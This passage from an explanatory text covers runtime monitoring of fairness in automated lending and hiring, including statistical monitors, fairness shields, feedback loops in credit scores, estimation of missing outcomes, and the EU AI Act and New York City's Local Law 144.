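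Checking after every decision makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, prove that a monitor of this kind, run forever on a fair coin, will be wrong at some point with probability one. They therefore offer a wider interval with a 95 percent chance of never being wrong. By their formula, its margin after 1,000 pairs is about 19 points instead of 9, and the warning comes after about 3,700 pairs instead of 738. A bank that acts on the first warning should use the wider interval and accept the delay.

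Computing time is not an obstacle. In tests on simulated lending and college admissions, a 2017 laptop took 13 microseconds per update for demographic parity and 54 for the most complicated measure tested. The number of applicants matters much more, particularly when successive cases may depend on one another. Henzinger and colleagues simulated a monitor that did not receive credit scores and had only a very cautious limit on how long earlier cases could affect later ones. They calculated that it would need about a trillion observations, far more than any bank has applicants, to bring the margin down to 10 points.

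### When the system changes

The approval monitor assumes that the probabilities stay the same, which rules out retraining. Suppose the bank has had no gap over 10,000 pairs, and a new model then creates a gap of 15 points. After another 1,000 pairs, the average gap over the whole period is only 1.4 points. A monitor that used only the latest 1,000 pairs would estimate the gap at 15 points, but its margin would never fall below 9 points.

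*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) uses RTLola, a language for describing calculations on incoming data, with timing requirements if needed. The paper tests this approach on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and on artificial data on hiring and university admissions. *FairMon* (2026) adds shorter ways to write fairness conditions. A bank could define the approval gap over the past 30 days and a trigger that signals a violation whenever a chosen condition is true. If the trigger used the gap without a margin of error, a few unusual days could set it off.

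*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines the monitoring problem for systems that change. The designer states in advance which kinds of change are possible, and the monitor has to be correct for all of them. Its correctness isn't guaranteed for changes the designer left out.

### Writing the requirement into the program

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Programming*, let programmers write a fairness requirement directly above the code that makes the decision. For the bank, it could be

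approval rate in group b / approval rate in group a > 0.8

The software checks the requirement as decisions come in, and can stop the program once there is enough statistical evidence of a violation. Programmers can combine several requirements with "and" or "or". They can also require similar people to get the same decision, but the software must then compare each new case with all the earlier ones. The comparison took 0.015 seconds with 10,000 earlier decisions and 0.6 seconds with a million.

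In one test, a program predicted incomes for a simulated population. The rate of high predictions for qualified women had to be at least 0.9 times the rate for qualified men. The actual ratio was about 0.7, and the monitoring software needed about 8,000 decisions to report the violation with 85 percent confidence. When the researchers lowered the ratio to 0.6, the software needed about 3,800. The researchers point out that a large company may receive thousands of job applications a day. A lender with 20 applicants a day would need more than a year to make 8,000 decisions.

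Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's method estimates each probability separately and then combines the margins of error, while Henzinger and colleagues estimate the whole expression at once. The second method is much more precise for long expressions but only slightly more precise for a simple approval gap, where it pairs each applicant from one group with an applicant from the other. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the same basic inequality gives a margin of 9.4 points for separate estimates and 8.6 for pairs. If group a has 9,000 applicants and group b has 1,000, separate estimates are more precise, with a margin of 6.2 points, because pairing leaves 8,000 applicants from group a unused.

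Neither monitor can run an attribute-flip test, because both use only decisions that the system made. A bank would still need a tool like Themis for that. While the program is stopped, applicants must wait or rely on loan officers, who may be less fair than the model.

### Software that changes decisions

A fairness shield goes further than a monitor because it receives each recommendation and can replace it before the applicant gets an answer. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes shields that guarantee a fairness measure will be within its limit at the end of a set number of decisions, or of each period, while changing the recommendations as little as possible.

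Suppose ten people from each group apply, and the approval rates may differ by at most 10 points. The bank has approved 5 of 10 in group a and 3 of 9 in group b when the last applicant arrives. If the model recommends refusal, the shield has to approve the loan anyway, because refusing it would leave a gap of 20 points. An identical applicant who came earlier might have been refused.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) makes the correction less abrupt. Its shield changes decisions with a probability that rises with the unfairness so far, so it might reverse a few refusals early instead of having to reverse one at the end. In exchange, the short-term limit holds only with high probability. The method also ensures that the measure eventually settles within a second, desired range.

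The 2025 thesis *Towards Responsible AI* describes four types of the earlier shield and tests them on benchmark datasets with models already trained to be fair. One type covers a single period, two reuse its calculation in every period, and the fourth has to repeat the calculation each time. Henzinger and colleagues add that these shields need precise probabilities for different inputs and outputs, which are hard to supply if refusals change who applies.

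The more serious danger in lending is that a shield can reliably enforce the wrong measure. To close the 15-point gap in the first lending table, it would have to approve 15 more people from group b. Only 6 of them would repay if the shield chose the best of those refused, and about 2 if it chose at random. Meta's Variance Reduction System also corrects results during use, but an unwanted advertisement harms the viewer far less than a default harms a borrower.

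### A stable approval gap can hide falling scores

Suppose the bank equalizes approval rates by using the lower threshold for group b. As a result, 14 of group b's 50 borrowers default, compared with 5 of 50 in group a. If a repayment adds 20 points and a default removes 150, group a's average score still rises by 1.5 points, but group b's falls by 13.8.

The approval gap is zero, but the gap in average scores has grown by 15.3 points. The bank can keep approval rates equal next year by lowering group b's threshold again. If borrowers do as well or badly as they did this year, the score gap will grow by another 15.3 points, and a monitor of approval rates will still show a gap of zero.

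Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, therefore monitor the gap in scores itself. The difficulty is that each loan changes the average that the monitor is trying to estimate. Their solution is to remove the known changes from the observed scores, estimate the starting average, and then add the changes back:

estimate = average of (each score − changes before it) + changes so far

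For example, suppose a group has 100 members, and its first three applicants have scores of 620, 600 and 640. The first gets a loan, defaults and loses 40 points, which lowers the group's average by 0.4. The bank refuses the second, so the average doesn't change again. Adding 0.4 to the second and third scores removes the effect of the default, and the three scores then average 620.3. Subtracting 0.4 from that gives an estimate of 619.9 for the group's current average.

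The monitor took about 3 microseconds per update. In lending simulations built with Google's software, it correctly tracked the score gap without information about the bank's policy.

The method treats the effect of each loan as known, so only the starting averages are statistically uncertain. A bank that only wants to know how far its own loans have widened the gap can add up the changes. It could also use the observed changes to improve a FairSense simulation.

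The estimate of the current gap depends on stronger assumptions. Everyone in a group must be equally likely to apply, refused applicants must keep their scores, and repayment results must be available immediately. If people with low scores stop applying, applicants' average score rises even though nobody's finances have improved.

### Estimating outcomes that never happened

For equal opportunity, the monitor needs to know how many refused applicants would have repaid. Henzinger and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting the measure:

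approval rate among good applicants = approval rate × repayment rate among borrowers / share of all applicants who would repay

The first two quantities are in the bank's records, but the third, the share of the group who would repay, must come from elsewhere. In the lending table with a single threshold, group b's figures give 0.35 × 0.857/0.40, or 75 percent, the same as for group a. If the bank wrongly believes that 35 percent of group b would repay instead of 40, it calculates 86 percent and wrongly concludes that group b has an 11-point advantage.

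Using only approved applicants would be worse. Everyone in that data got a loan, so the approval rate among good applicants is 100 percent in both groups, and the measured gap is always zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* instead uses the true outcomes for approved applicants and fills in the missing outcomes for everyone else with a second model's predictions.

Errors in those predictions can hide unfairness. Suppose that 30 good applicants from group b get loans and 20 do not, so the group's true approval rate among good applicants is 60 percent. If the second model identifies only 10 of those 20 as good, the calculated rate is 30/40, or 75 percent. When the rate in group a is also 75 percent, the two groups appear equal despite a real gap of 15 points.

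The method therefore estimates how wrong the predictions are for refused applicants. It measures the errors among people approved at any stage of training, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. For example, suppose people with irregular incomes are 10 percent of those approved and 40 percent of those refused, so each approved person with an irregular income counts four times. The second model overestimates repayment by 2 points for people with regular incomes and underestimates it by 10 points for people with irregular incomes. Its average error is +0.8 points among approved applicants but −2.8 among refused ones. Without the weights, the bank would think the predictions for refused applicants were slightly too high, when they are too low.

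The correction works only if the bank has approved some applicants like those it refused. If it has never lent to anyone with an irregular income, there is nobody to give more weight to, so the algorithm encourages some exploratory approvals. The correction also assumes that the recorded features include everything relevant that influenced the decision, and that the likelihood of repayment for people with the same features and group doesn't change over time. The first assumption fails if loan officers act on something they heard in an interview and didn't write down, and the second could fail in a recession.

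Even then, the remaining uncertainty reduces the gap the bank can allow. For a measure that compares the share of people in each group who would repay, the true gap is at most 10 points whenever the measured gap and the bias from the predictions are each at most 5 points. The condition for equal opportunity is stricter.

### Missing people and missing attributes

The bank cannot fill in outcomes for people who never apply, because it has none of their features to base a prediction on. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of voice assistants, which work less well for non-native speakers of English. If dissatisfied users leave, the company has even less data on their accents, and the average satisfaction of the remaining users may rise. Counting active users by group could show who is leaving, but the company would have to ask former users why they left. A bank could similarly compare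 its applicants with local population figures.

The bank can't make any of these comparisons without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. It could ask applicants to volunteer the information, or estimate it from names and addresses. Such estimates tend to make gaps look smaller. If two groups are the same size and 20 percent of each is assigned to the wrong one, a true gap of 15 points appears as 9. A warning set at 10 points would miss this gap even with many applicants.

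### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies most systems for credit scoring and hiring as high-risk. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale or into use, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

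This clearly covers a lending model that keeps updating itself from its own approvals. It is less clear whether it covers a model that the bank replaces each year with a newly trained one. A fixed model that lowers borrowers' scores and then uses those scores to assess them also creates a feedback loop, but it does not continue to learn.

The Act's monitoring duties are broader. Article 72 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, to follow a written plan for collecting and analyzing performance data throughout a system's life. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report risks. Banks can meet this monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance. The Act does not prescribe a fairness measure, a maximum gap or a schedule of tests, so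 a plan that tracks only overall accuracy might miss every example in this section.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring and hiring until December 2, 2027 at the latest. A company can check the current consolidated text to see which date applies to it.

### New York City's audit rule

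New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower but much more specific. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

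If the tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Rates of 35 and 50 percent give an impact ratio of 0.70. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The groups are defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.70 can remain in use, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

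The scoring test can miss a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, women get 10 percent of the interviews.

The two laws would catch different problems:

| Problem | EU AI Act | New York City audit |
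|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool selects men more often | Yes, if the monitoring plan compares groups | Yes, at the next audit |
| Recruiters reject women with high scores | Possibly, through the employer's monitoring | No, because the audit compares only the scores |
| Women stop applying | Only if the plan tracks applications | No |
| A hiring tool that learns from its own choices grows more biased | Yes, the rule on feedback loops applies | Only once the rates have changed |
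| Loans from a fixed model lower group b's credit scores | Only if the plan tracks borrowers | No, the law does not cover lending |
| A bank refuses reliable borrowers | Only if the plan estimates missing outcomes | No, the law does not cover lending |

An annual audit can easily miss a drop in applications from women. If 100 women and 100 men apply one year and the tool selects half of each group, the ratio of their selection rates is 1.0. If only 40 women apply the next year and the tool again selects half of each group, the ratio is still 1.0, but the number of women selected has fallen from 50 to 20.

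Article 72 of the EU Act also requires monitoring to cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant. That could apply to the two banks that buy the same model and therefore refuse the same people. Neither bank can normally see the other's decisions, but the company that sold them the model must collect data on the model's performance and could ask both banks for it.
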